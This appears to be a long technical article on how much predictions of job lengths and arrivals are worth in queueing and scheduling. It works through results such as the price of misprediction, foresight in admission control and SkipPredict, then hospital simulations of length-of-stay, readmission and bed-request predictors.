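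If the predictor is right with probability $q$, the average wait is $10-9q$ and the value of the prediction is $9(q-0.5)$. The value rises in a straight line from $q=0.5$, without the flat start of the frost grower's curve, because the jobs look alike beforehand and there is no default order. If one customer's job were the shorter one 70% of the time, the default would be to serve that customer first, with an average wait of 3.7, and a predictor would add nothing until it was right more than 70% of the time.

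The value of a prediction also depends on how much the job lengths differ. With jobs of length 9 and 10, the second job waits 9.5 on average if the order is random and 9 if the shorter job goes first, so perfect prediction saves only 0.5.

Perfect prediction reduces the average wait across all jobs but can make individual jobs wait longer. For two jobs of lengths 1 and 10, it cuts the short job's average wait from 5 to 0 but raises the long job's from 0.5 to 1.

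### Knowing when jobs will arrive

Knowing when jobs will arrive can also help in running a server. Spencer, Sudan and Xu, in *Queuing with Future Information* (2014, first released in 2012), studied a manager who can send some jobs elsewhere. Jobs arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda < 1$ per unit of time. The server handles $1-p$ jobs per unit of time, and the manager may redirect up to $p$. One of their examples is a company with its own server and a contract for a fixed amount of cloud computing. Redirected jobs have no delay, and the manager aims to keep the average queue for the server as short as possible.

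Without knowledge of the future, a near-optimal rule under heavy load is to redirect a job whenever the queue has reached a certain length. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the average queue under the best such rule grows without limit. If the manager knows all future arrivals and service times, it approaches a constant:

$$\text{no foresight: } \log_{1/(1-p)}\frac{1}{1-\lambda},\qquad\qquad \text{full foresight: } \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

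For $p$ = 0.1, the first formula gives about 44 jobs at a load of 0.99 and 66 at 0.999, compared with a limit of 9 under foresight. These leading-order figures describe how the queue grows as the load approaches 1 and can be far off at any particular load. The table adds the average queues under the two rules that Spencer and colleagues analyse.

| Load ($\lambda$) | No foresight, leading-order formula | No foresight, threshold rule | Full foresight |
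|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 44 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 66 | 36 | 9.1 |
| 0.9999 | 87 | 57 | 9.0 |

Foresight therefore shortens the queue by about 7 jobs at a load of 0.99, not 34. The reduction grows to 27 jobs at 0.999 and 48 at 0.9999, and it keeps growing without limit as the load approaches 1.

If the server always took the newest job first and never redirected any, some jobs would never be served, because jobs arrive faster than the server can handle them. The foresight rule redirects those jobs as they arrive. It therefore starts redirecting just before a rush and stops as soon as the server can handle the jobs that are coming. The threshold rule starts only when the queue is already long, so every job in that queue has to wait.

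The foresight rule suits only heavy loads. It redirects no more jobs than it must, so at a load of 0.95 it uses half of the manager's allowance and leaves an average queue of 18. The threshold rule, which uses no information about the future, has a queue of about 7 at that load, so perfect information can lead to worse results than none if the rule that uses it doesn't suit the conditions.

Spencer and colleagues prove that the manager can achieve the same result with a lookahead window of only $C\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ units of time, where the constant $C$ depends on $p$. Each tenfold cut in spare capacity lengthens the necessary window by the same amount.

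Kuang Xu (2015), in *Necessity of Future Information in Admission Control*, proved that for some smaller constant $c$, as the load approaches 1, a lookahead window shorter than $c\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ leaves the queue growing at the same logarithmic rate as with no foresight. Noisy predictions can't do better than exact ones, so the limit applies to them too.

The theorem still allows a short window to cut the queue by a constant factor, which could be a large improvement for a real service. Xu cites numerical results from a similar model in which limited and noisy predictions brought sizeable gains.

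A more precise average arrival rate cannot replace information about particular arrivals. The threshold rule in the table already uses the exact average rates. Walton and Xu (2021) suggest in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* that a rough estimate of arrival times over the next two minutes may be more useful than a very accurate estimate of the day's average rate.

### Ordering jobs by predicted length

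The two-job calculation extends to any number of jobs that are all waiting at the start. Each job waits for those ahead of it, so the total wait is the sum, over all pairs of jobs, of the length of whichever goes first. For jobs of lengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ this gives

$$\text{total wait}=\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\min(x_i,x_j)+\sum_{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}|x_i-x_j|.$$

No prediction can reduce the first sum. The second depends only on which pairs of jobs are in the wrong order and how much their lengths differ. A predictor that doubles every length is therefore as good as a perfect one, and putting two jobs of similar length in the wrong order adds little to the second sum.

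Mitzenmacher (2019), in *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, works through the case of $n_s$ short jobs of length $s$ and $n_\ell$ long jobs of length $\ell$. A predictor labels each job, and the server takes those labelled "short" first. Let $e$ be the share of short jobs with the wrong label plus the share of long jobs with the wrong label. With a large number $n$ of jobs, the average wait is approximately

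$$\frac{n_s^2 s+n_\ell^2\ell+n_sn_\ell\,[(2-e)s+e\ell]}{2n}.$$

Labels are perfect at $e=0$ and random at $e=1$. The wait rises linearly between these two points, so the relative value is $1-e$. If "short" is the event to predict, $1-e$ equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is the peak relative value in the cost-loss model. A scheduler whose jobs all look alike always gets this peak value.

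With 50 jobs of length 1 and 50 of length 10, for example, the average wait is 272 in random order and 160 with the short jobs first. If the predictor mislabels 20% of each kind, the average wait is 205, and the relative value is again 0.6.

Mitzenmacher uses the term "price of misprediction" for the outcome with predictions divided by the outcome of the same rule with perfect information. Here it is 205/160, or 1.28. For two job lengths it can't exceed

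$$1+\frac{e}{2}\left(\sqrt{\ell/s}-1\right),$$

which is 1.43 when long jobs are ten times as long as short ones and $e$ = 0.4, and 2.8 when they are a hundred times as long.

The price is 1 for a perfect predictor, but it does not show how much a predictor improves on random order. A price of 1.28 would be a poor result if the wait in random order were 1.30 times the wait with perfect predictions. In this example it is 1.70 times as long, so the predictor is useful.

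### A very noisy predictor in a busy queue

Mitzenmacher tested weak predictions by generating them at random from the true job lengths. The job lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which produces many short jobs and a few long ones. The prediction for a job of length $x$ is drawn from an exponential distribution with average $x$. More than half of these predictions are wrong by a factor of more than two, and the correlation between predicted and true lengths is only 0.58.

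For jobs that are all waiting at the start, the price of misprediction is exactly 4/3. Two jobs are enough to show why. The predictor puts job 1 first with probability $x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, so the expected wait for a given pair is

$$x_1\cdot\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2}+x_2\cdot\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}=\frac{2x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2}.$$

Averaged over all pairs, this is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the jobs run in the right order and 1 when the order is random. The predictor therefore obtains two thirds of the value of perfect prediction. It orders 75% of pairs correctly, which would give it half of that value if its errors were spread evenly. It does better because most of its errors involve jobs of similar length.

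Predictions are worth more when jobs keep arriving. Suppose jobs arrive at random at rate $\lambda$ and the server always picks the shortest one waiting, without interrupting the job in progress. A job of length $x$ then waits on average

$$\mathbf{E}[W(x)]=\frac{\lambda\,\mathbf{E}[S^2]}{2(1-\rho_x)^2},$$

where $S$ is the length of a random job and $\rho_x$ is the share of the server's time that jobs no longer than $x$ take up. A short job has few jobs ahead of it in the order, so $\rho_x$ is small and it hardly notices that the server is busy. With predictions, the formula is the same except that $\rho_x$ covers the jobs with shorter predicted lengths. The table shows the average time in the system, including service.

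| Load | First come, first served | Noisy predictions | True lengths | Price of misprediction | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 29.1 | 18.5 | 1.57 | 0.87 |

As load rises, the predictor looks worse when judged by the price of misprediction but better when judged by relative value. Errors add more delay in a busy queue, but the delay without predictions grows even faster. The saving is the relevant figure for deciding whether to install the predictor, and it rises from 0.2 per job at a load of 0.5 to 71 at 0.99. For deciding whether to improve the predictor, the relevant figure is the remaining gap, which grows from 0.1 to 10.6 over the same range.

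The formulas assume a single server and random arrivals, so researchers who want to estimate the value of predictions in a working hospital generally have to simulate the hospital. The formulas also assume that prediction errors are independent from job to job. A predictor that underestimated every job that arrived on a Monday would break that assumption.

### Limiting the damage from wrong predictions

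The results so far are averages for predictors with known errors. Since about 2018, computer scientists have also looked for rules that work well when predictions are right and do limited harm when they are wrong, without assuming anything about how errors arise. The survey *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) divides the quantity a rule is meant to minimize by the lowest value possible in hindsight. A rule is $\alpha$-consistent if this ratio approaches $\alpha$ as prediction error goes to zero, and $\beta$-robust if the ratio never exceeds $\beta$, however bad the predictions are.

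The simplest example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. Without a prediction, she can rent for 100 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. If she trusts a prediction completely, she pays the minimum when it is right. But if it is wrong and she expects a short season, she could keep renting for years and pay far more than the price of the skis.

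A compromise uses a number $r$ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is for more than 100 days, she buys on day $100r$, and otherwise she waits until day $100/r$. Her cost is then at most $1+r$ times the minimum if the prediction is right and $1+1/r$ times if it is wrong. With $r$ = 0.5 the limits are 1.5 and 3, and with $r$ = 0.2 they are 1.2 and 6. Setting $r$ = 1 ignores the prediction and gives a limit of 2 in both cases. Lowering the limit for wrong predictions therefore raises the limit for right ones.

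Queues are harder to protect from prediction errors. When job lengths are known, the best rule is to serve the job with the shortest remaining time, interrupting the current job if a shorter one arrives. *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates* (Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher, 2021) shows that this rule can perform disastrously with estimated lengths, even if the estimates are always close.

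Suppose a job needs 1,000 units of time but the estimate is 900. After 900 units, its estimated remaining time is zero, so the server puts it ahead of every other job. A job of length 1 that arrives at that moment has to wait 100 units. Even if every estimate is at least $\beta$ times the true length, the average time in the system can be $\lambda(1-\beta)^2\,\mathbf{E}[S^2]/2$ or more. When very long jobs are common enough, $\mathbf{E}[S^2]$ is infinite and so is the average delay, although the same rule can keep the delay finite when it uses true lengths.

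Two small changes fix this, and both give a guarantee that depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, where estimates lie between $\beta$ times and $\alpha$ times the true length.

- The server can rank jobs by their original estimates and ignore how much work it has already done on them. The average time in the system is then at most $1.5\,\alpha/\beta$ times the optimum.
- It can rank jobs by estimated remaining time but let a job's rank slip back towards its starting level once the job overruns. The limit is $3.5\,\alpha/\beta$, and the result approaches the optimum as the estimates become exact.

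Neither rule requires knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. But no rule for this kind of queue can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the optimum when estimates are arbitrarily bad, because even the best rule without estimates can be worse than the optimum by any factor.

These worst-case limits don't always prove that predictions help. If estimates are within 20% of the truth, $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.5 and the first rule guarantees at most 2.25 times the optimum. With exponential job lengths and a load of 0.8, the optimum is 2.35, so the guarantee is 5.3, which is worse than the 5.0 that first come, first served gives without estimates. At a load of 0.9, the guarantee is 8.0 and first come, first served gives 10.0, so the estimates must be worth at least 2.0. Scully and colleagues suggest comparing rules with the best one that knows only the distribution of job lengths, which is the baseline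 needed to measure the value of a prediction.

Interruptions can also add overhead. *Learning-Augmented Online Scheduling with Parsimonious Preemption* (2026) analyses how a scheduler with predicted job lengths can accept longer delays in order to interrupt jobs less often.

### Predictions that use the server's time

All of these results ignore the resources needed to make predictions. *SkipPredict* (Shahout and Mitzenmacher, 2024) considers two ways to account for them. In the first, something outside the system makes the predictions, and the analyst adds a fixed penalty per job to the average delay. Mitzenmacher's noisy predictor reduces the average delay by 4.6 units at a load of 0.9 but by only 0.2 at a load of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5 units per prediction, using the predictor would therefore lower the total at the higher load and raise it at the lower one.

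In the second, the server makes the predictions itself and can't work on jobs while it does. Predictions can then be harmful at high load, where they would otherwise be most valuable. At a load of 0.99, the server has only 1% of its time to spare. If predicting a job's length takes more than about 1% of the average job's time, predicting every job overloads the server and the queue grows forever, whereas first come, first served would have kept it stable.

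SkipPredict, the rule in the paper's title, reduces the resources used for prediction by working in two stages. It starts by predicting whether each job is short or long, which takes few resources. The server handles the jobs predicted to be short first, in order of arrival. Only the remaining jobs get a more resource-intensive prediction of their length, and the server takes them in order of predicted remaining time.

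If job lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and the cut-off is 1, about 37% of jobs are long. In some of the paper's simulations, the cheap prediction costs 0.5 and the expensive one costs 2. At those costs, if jobs are sorted accurately and only the long ones get the expensive prediction, predictions cost an average of 0.5 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.24 per job, compared with 2 if every job gets the expensive one.

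In those simulations, SkipPredict did best when the load was high and one of its two predictions used far more resources than the other. When they used about the same, giving every job the more resource-intensive one could be better. First come, first served was a reasonable choice at low loads with exponentially distributed job lengths, and the better option at extremely high loads, where making predictions could overload the server.

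If cheap predictions aren't available, the server can learn something about a job without a prediction by starting it. A rule called DelayPredict runs each job for a limited time and makes an expensive prediction only if the job is still unfinished. When an expensive prediction cost 4, DelayPredict performed better than SkipPredict if the cheap prediction cost 3.5, and worse if it cost 0.5.

### How few jobs need a prediction

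In *Sparse Predict and Demote*, Liu, Lykouris and colleagues (2026) asked how little information about job lengths a scheduler needs. Their simplest rule uses only whether each job is longer than a cut-off. Jobs above the cut-off go to a low-priority queue, which the server works on only when the main queue is empty. They set the cut-off so that the share of jobs demoted equals the server's spare capacity. At a load of 0.99, for example, the longest 1% of jobs are demoted. These jobs wait much longer, but demoting them speeds up the other 99%.

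The scheduler doesn't need to ask about every job. It can lower the cut-off so that more jobs qualify, then ask about a random sample just large enough to demote the same 1%. The table applies their formulas to exponential job lengths with an average of 1 and a load of 0.99, and ignores the resources used to make predictions.

| What the scheduler learns | Average time in the system | Relative value |
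|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 0 |
| For a random tenth of jobs, whether the length is above 2.3 | 46.5 | 0.65 |
| For every job, whether the length is above 4.6 | 29.5 | 0.86 |
| The exact length of every job | 17.6 | 1 |

One correct answer about each job is worth about as much as Mitzenmacher's noisy estimate of every job's length. Asking about one job in ten provides almost two thirds of the value of perfect prediction.

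The share of jobs that need a prediction falls towards zero as the load approaches 1. Liu and colleagues prove that the average time in the system nevertheless stays within a constant factor of the optimum, as long as very long jobs are no more common than in a lognormal distribution. They also calculated results for four distributions of job length when predictions take up server time. At loads from 0.85 to 0.99, the average time was at most 4.7 times what a scheduler would achieve with perfect information that took no server time. At the highest load they tested, which left the server idle for one hundred-millionth of the time, the rule used predictions for at most one job in 70,000.

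At that load, each prediction took about a ten-thousandth of the average job's time. Predicting every job would have used ten thousand times the spare capacity, but the predictions the rule made used at most about 14% of that capacity.

A constant factor can still be large, and a rule that uses no predictions beat the new rule at some moderate loads. This rule always serves the job that has received the least work so far. It also stays within a constant factor of the optimum when extremely long jobs are common, as in many power-law distributions. In that case, a job that has already run for a long time probably has a lot of work left, so its progress provides much of the information a prediction would. For the distribution with the fewest long jobs, though, the rule was up to 52 times worse than the optimum.

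Between the lognormal and power-law cases, one yes/no answer per job isn't enough, because the low-priority queue receives jobs of very different lengths and serving them in order of arrival wastes too much time. The scheduler needs the actual lengths of the jobs it demotes, but again only for a share of arrivals that shrinks to zero.

### What inexact answers and bad timing cost

Errors in these predictions matter most when they are all in the same direction. Suppose every estimate in the example with a cut-off of 4.6 is 20% too low. Only jobs longer than 5.8 then appear to exceed the cut-off, so the scheduler demotes 0.3% of jobs instead of 1%. The average time in the system rises from 29.5 to 41.1, and the relative value falls from 0.86 to 0.72. Lowering the cut-off by 20% reverses both changes completely.

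Liu and colleagues use the same correction when they know only that errors stay within some percentage of the true length. For lognormal or lighter-tailed distributions, it keeps the average time within a constant factor of the optimum for any fixed error limit below 100%, even if an adversary chooses the errors. The constant may be larger when the errors are larger, so accuracy may still have value.

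When predictions use the server's time, the scheduler also has to request them at the right moment. With lognormal job lengths, a job that has already run for a long time is likely to need much more, so predictions requested late identify many jobs worth demoting. Requesting them at arrival takes so many more predictions that it can overload the server. If the distribution makes very long jobs extremely rare, a job that has run for a long time is probably almost finished, and requesting predictions late can cause the overload instead.

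This can happen below full capacity. In one calculation at a load of 0.9, asking in the first 17% of the possible period made the queue grow without limit, even though every answer was correct.

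## Simulating a working system with predictors of different quality, from 2021

Researchers simulate a hospital with and without the prediction because formulas for a single server don't fit a system with many wards, staff who work only on some days, and patients who may occupy the same bed for weeks. Since 2021, several groups have run such simulations with real patient records.

### How to trace the value curve

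The simulation uses a record of real arrivals, including when each patient came, what they needed and how long they stayed. Before testing any predictor, the researcher checks that the simulation reproduces the hospital's actual waits and bed occupancy. The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. Replay the same arrivals under the best rule that needs no prediction, the present rule, the real model, a series of synthetic predictors and a perfect predictor. A synthetic predictor is an artificial one, made by adding controlled error to the true outcomes, so the researcher can set its quality at will.
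2. Retune the operating policy for each predictor, using different months from those in the final comparison.
3. Repeat the comparison with fewer arrivals and with more.
4. Repeat it with fresh random draws, and report each gain over the baseline with its margin of error.

Retuning can determine whether a predictor appears useful. Suppose patients stay 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a synthetic predictor adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each patient's true length of stay. A planner who uses its predictions unadjusted has a typical error of 5 days, compared with 3 days for a planner who assumes everyone stays 5 days. If stays and noise both follow a normal distribution, patients predicted to stay 15 days will stay only 7.6 days on average. A planner who corrects for this has a typical error of 2.6 days, slightly lower than the 3 days without a prediction.

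Replaying the same arrivals for every predictor makes small differences between predictors easier to detect. Suppose the average wait has a standard deviation of 20 minutes across simulated months, mostly because some months are busier. If the researcher tests two predictors on separate months, the difference between their average waits has a standard deviation of 28 minutes. If both are tested on the same months and their waits have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 9 minutes, and the researcher needs only a tenth as many months for the same precision.

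### Building a synthetic predictor

The simplest way to simulate predictions of a quantity such as days in hospital is to add random noise to the true value. Smet, Doneda and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management*, drew the noise from a normal distribution. Its standard deviation determines how widely the predictions scatter, and its mean determines whether they are too long or too short on average.

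To simulate a predictor of categories, the researcher flips true labels at set rates. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, uses a table with one row for each true label, listing the chance that the predictor gives each possible answer. With two labels, the table reduces to a hit rate and a false alarm rate. With more labels, the researcher also has to decide which wrong answers are common. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) starts from an optimal schedule and corrupts a share of its assignments of large jobs, raising the share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It varies missing and wrong assignments separately.

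Such sweeps can require solving a hard scheduling problem thousands of times, so Smet also tested a shortcut that measures the loss from each wrong label separately and adds up the losses. The shortcut closely matched the full simulation for some problems but did worse where simultaneous errors interact, as when two underestimated patients need the same bed.

A researcher who already has a real model can instead shrink its errors. If the model predicted 10 days for a patient who stayed 20, halving the error gives a prediction of 15. This preserves the model's bias and the kinds of patients it gets wrong.

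Each method can mislead when errors cluster in the hardest cases. Shi, Mahdian and colleagues (2022) studied the heart centre of an American children's hospital in *Surgical Scheduling via Optimization and Machine Learning with Long-Tailed Data*. They found that the 5.7% of patients who stayed in intensive care for more than 30 days accounted for 42% of occupied bed-days, and their model underestimated most of the long stays.

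In a simplified ward of 100 patients, 94 stay 5 days and 6 stay 60 days. A model is right about everyone except three of the long-stay patients, for whom it predicts 5 days. Its root-mean-square error is 9.5 days. A synthetic predictor with normal noise of the same size would nearly always identify all six long-stay patients, because the 55-day difference between short and long stays is almost six times the noise. A simulation with this predictor would make the model look much better than it is.

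Halving the size of each of the model's errors causes a similar problem. The model now predicts 32.5 days for the three missed patients, far above the 5 days it predicts for the others, so the planner can identify all three. A real improvement might find one of the three and still miss the other two. Completely correcting a random share of the errors would imitate that better.

Flipping labels at random can also overstate the harm of an error when harm grows with the length of a hospital stay. In *Assessing the impact of emergency department short stay units using length-of-stay prediction*, Cevik, Kavaklioglu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to separate stays of more than 72 hours from shorter ones. The long stays that it labelled "short" lasted 176 hours on average, compared with 263 hours for those it labelled correctly. Random flipping would mislabel longer stays, averaging 255 hours.

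### Accuracy, timing and staff time

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* replayed 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital from 2017 and 2018. After 969 of them (5%), the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days. In the simulation, a clinician sees up to eight patients each working day, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and tries to prevent their readmission.

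Two of the four models give a prediction as soon as surgery ends, one with laboratory results and one without. The other two, the established LACE and HOSPITAL scores, need the length of the stay, so they give a prediction only on the day the patient leaves. The table shows how many of the patients seen were later readmitted. Its last row assumes that patients picked at random have the average readmission rate.

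| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with laboratory results | 0.85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Early, without laboratory results | 0.73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE, on the last day | 0.74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL, on the last day | 0.72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | about 43 | about 85 | about 210 |

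The early model without laboratory results ranks patients no better than LACE but finds 64 more readmissions on the Monday schedule. A clinician using LACE can see only patients who leave that day, while one using the early model can choose from everyone recovering that day. The advantage falls to 46 on the five-day schedule because the extra working days partly make up for LACE's later prediction.

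Adding laboratory results finds another 103 readmissions on the Monday schedule and 170 on the five-day one. The researchers emphasise that the relative improvement shrinks from 66% to 34%, because seeing more patients compensates for a weaker model. But the number of readmissions found is the relevant measure of a prediction's value, and by that measure the improvement grew. It would eventually fall to zero as clinicians saw more patients, since a clinician who saw everyone would need no model. The study doesn't include a perfect predictor, but no model could have found more than 969 readmissions, and the best one found 672 on the five-day schedule.

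More staff time could make up for a less accurate model, but it cost more. A clinician using LACE five days a week found more readmissions than one using the best model only on Mondays. If the clinician prevents a tenth of the readmissions found, the five-day LACE programme prevents 46 and the Monday programme 26. The Monday programme still has the larger net saving, about $302,000 compared with $208,000, because its staff time costs $72,600 instead of $453,750.

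### Sorting patients into a short-stay unit

Cevik and colleagues simulated what would happen if a Toronto hospital opened a separate unit for patients expected to leave within 72 hours. They replayed the actual arrival times of 4,597 patients, two thirds of whom stayed more than 72 hours. The simulated hospital had 70 ward beds and 10 short-stay beds. Long-stay patients placed in the short-stay unit by mistake moved to the ward queue after 72 hours.

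| Labels | Correct labels | Average wait for a ward bed (hours) | Patients in the waiting area | Short-stay beds in use | Room cleanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 12.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6,793 |
| Learned model | 71% | 17.7 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 7,551 |
| Learned model, predicts "short" more often | 69% | 14.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 7,395 |
| Random | 49% | 7.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 7,900 |

Random labels gave the shortest wait, partly because a mislabelled long-stay patient's wait for a ward bed was counted only once they joined the ward queue. But the waiting area also held fewer people, because random labels sent half the long-stay patients to the short-stay unit and kept it nearly full. With perfect labels, almost four of the unit's ten beds were empty while people waited elsewhere.

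The operating rule is at fault because it reserves beds for one kind of patient even when those beds are empty. The natural baseline for this hospital is a rule that puts any patient in any free bed, which would need no prediction. Without that comparison, the simulation can't show how much the labels reduce waiting time.

The number of room cleanings, which reflects how often patients move or leave, gives a more sensible ranking. With unlimited beds, perfect labels led to 1,563 fewer cleanings than random labels, and the learned model achieved 82% of that reduction. With 80 beds, perfect labels led to 1,107 fewer cleanings, and the learned model achieved only 32% of that reduction. Cevik and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of accuracy to full beds, which leave staff little choice about where to put patients. In the queueing formulas, by contrast, predictions of job length become more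 valuable as load rises, because a scheduler can still choose which job to serve next however long the queue is.

The 2021 simulation also included hypothetical predictors with error rates of 10% and 20%. Labelling long stays as "short" added more cleanings than labelling short stays as "long", but it shortened the wait for a ward bed, while the opposite error lengthened it. A hospital therefore has to choose which outcome it cares about before deciding which errors a model should avoid.

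### Surgery scheduling with perfect knowledge of length of stay

Shi and colleagues wanted to prevent days with ten or more planned-surgery patients in intensive care at the children's heart centre, because surgeons often had to cancel operations when the unit was full. They replayed 596 operations from September 2018 to March 2020 and compared their schedules with those staff had made, mostly on paper.

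An optimiser that was given the exact length of each stay in advance, and scheduled patients in monthly batches, eliminated all the crowded days. Half the patients also had their operation at least 10 days earlier than under the hospital's own schedule. An optimiser that was also given every future arrival reduced waiting further, bringing the median date forward by 51 days.

The real model predicted stays of more than five days with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the best models in an earlier review. But when the optimiser treated the model's predictions as certain, it improved results only slightly at best. Most settings improved either crowding or waiting times but worsened the other.

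The researchers also gave the optimiser the correct range for each patient's stay (up to 1 day, 2 to 5, 6 to 10, or more than 10). This reduced crowding substantially without delaying operations, so a model would not have needed to predict the exact day. The real model put 53% of patients in the right range, but only 33% of those who stayed more than 10 days. Identifying more of these long stays could therefore have helped a great deal, while predicting short stays more precisely would have added little.

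Changing the policy recovered part of the gain without a better model. Shi and colleagues recorded the model's past errors and had the optimiser plan for several possible stays per patient. Sampling both overestimates and underestimates did not beat the hospital's own schedule. A more cautious version, which kept the underestimates but replaced every overestimate with the prediction itself, reduced both crowding and average waits with suitable settings, though it still fell well short of the result with perfect knowledge.

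The researchers ran each random version 90 times per setting, then tested the methods on 100 artificial sequences of patients, drawn from the original predictions and errors. The cautious method again did well. The error record included errors from the test patients themselves, an advantage a hospital would lack, but the researchers expected this to matter little.

### Length-of-stay accuracy against freedom to reschedule

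Smet and colleagues examined whether a hospital can make up for inaccurate predictions by changing its plans later. They built five test cases, each covering eight weeks and three surgical specialties, from the records of Belgium's largest university hospital.

Every Friday, an optimiser chooses patients from the waiting list for the following week. It gives each one a day, an operating theatre and a ward, so that the predicted stays fit the available beds. True stays become known after surgery. On each weekday, a second optimiser repairs the plan for the remaining days, cancelling an operation only if the permitted changes can't make everyone fit. The researchers compared four degrees of freedom:

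| Permitted changes | Cancellations | Patients whose plans change | Shortfall of actual from planned bed occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the operation | Most | Fewest | About 7% |
| Admit to a different ward | Intermediate | Intermediate | About 5% |
| Transfer patients already in hospital | Intermediate | About 10 fewer than with a different admission ward | About 5% |
| All three | Fewest | Most | About 5% |

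The figures are for predictions that are right on average but wrong for individual patients. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the error from 0 to 5 days and the mean error from 3 days too short to 3 days too long. They ran each combination five times in each test case, for a total of 1,050 runs.

More accurate predictions gave better schedules, but the gains were uneven. Occupancy was highest with perfect predictions, fell as soon as errors appeared and then levelled off. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors from 5 to 3 days barely changed occupancy, and only reductions below 3 days had much effect. The cost of repairs also levelled off and sometimes even fell as errors grew. One reason is that some patients leave earlier than predicted and free beds for those who stay longer.

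Many real models are in the range where improvement brings little benefit. In the literature that Smet and colleagues reviewed, one model for general inpatients had a typical error of 3.1 days and another 5.4. A hospital that reduced its error from 5.4 days to 3.1 would gain almost nothing in occupancy, and would have to reduce it further to see a benefit.

Being able to change plans partly made up for inaccurate predictions. When every prediction was exact, all four policies gave identical results because no plans had to change. When predictions had errors, being able to use other wards reduced the occupancy shortfall from about 7% to 5%. Allowing all three changes didn't raise occupancy further but did prevent more cancellations. Postponing alone worked badly, partly because it pushed some patients beyond the end of the planning period.

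This flexibility has drawbacks that the simulation doesn't measure. Transfers are uncomfortable for patients and take up staff time in two wards. Patients in an unfamiliar ward may have nurses with less experience of their kind of surgery. The optimiser penalises a postponement, a change of ward and a transfer equally, so a hospital with different priorities could prefer another policy.

The runs with biased predictions also show the effect of deliberately leaving a margin, because adding three days to every prediction has the same effect as using a predictor that is three days too long on average. This bias reduced cancellations but left more people on the waiting list and more beds empty. Predictions that were too short had the opposite effects. Finding the best margin at each level of accuracy would require judging how many extra people on the waiting list are as bad as one cancelled operation.

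The study does not compare outcomes with and without a prediction, because all 42 of its combinations include one. A planner without a prediction could use the average stay for each type of operation. For one group of heart patients in the literature review, stays averaged 2.6 days with a standard deviation of 2.25. Assuming the average for everyone in that group would give a typical error of 2.25 days, which is below the 3 days at which accuracy began to help. A synthetic predictor with an error of 5 days would be far worse for these patients than using the average.

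The normally distributed noise also produces fewer large errors than real models make. With a standard deviation of 5 days, the simulated predictor would almost never mistake a 40-day stay for a 5-day one, as real models often do. The benefit of flexibility may therefore be larger in a hospital where a few unpredictable patients occupy many of the beds.

### Requesting beds before the decision to admit

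Emergency departments usually ask for a hospital bed only after a doctor decides to admit the patient. The patient then "boards", or waits in the emergency department, while staff find and prepare a bed. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking earlier would shorten the wait, using a simulation of a large North Carolina department based on its 2019 records.

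A crude predictor uses information from the first assessment to divide patients into two equal groups, with admission chances of 8.5% and 57.7%. Every hour, the department requests a total number of beds, without assigning them to particular patients.

| When the department requests beds | Average boarding time (minutes) | Average time in the department, all patients (minutes) | Average idle time of a requested bed (minutes) |
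|---|---|---|---|
| After each decision to admit (current practice) | 248 | 407 | 0 |
| Early, for the expected number of admissions | 96 | 349 | 35 |
| Early, for every patient | 77 | 342 | 357 |
| Early, under the three tuned policies | 77 to 179 | 342 to 381 | 95 to 1 |

The tuned policies cut boarding time by 30 to 70%, depending on how much idle bed time managers would accept. A version of the newsvendor rule, named after the problem of how many newspapers to stock before knowing the day's demand, generally gave the best balance between boarding and idle beds. If boarding is four times as bad as leaving a bed idle for the same time, the department should request another bed whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This applies the cost-loss model's threshold rule to each successive bed. The actual policy also penalises large requests, because sudden batches can slow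 the wards.

Suppose the department has 20 patients from each group, each with a 90% chance of a decision in the next eight hours. Five beds are in preparation, each with an 80% chance of being ready by then. On average, 11.9 patients will be admitted and 4 beds will be ready, so the department will need 7.9 more beds, with a standard deviation of 2.7. To keep the chance of running short at 20%, it should request about 10. The two beds above the average allow for uncertainty, and a perfect predictor would make them unnecessary.

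The department would still request about 10 beds if it knew only that a third of all patients need admission, although the standard deviation would be 3.0 instead of 2.7. The predictor matters more when one group is unusually large. With 40 patients, the split between the groups typically differs from 20–20 by about three patients, which changes the expected need by 1.4 beds. These figures suggest that much of the reduction in boarding comes from requesting beds early and pooling the requests, and less from telling patients apart. Simulating early requests based only on the average admission rate would show how much of the reduction remains without the predictor.

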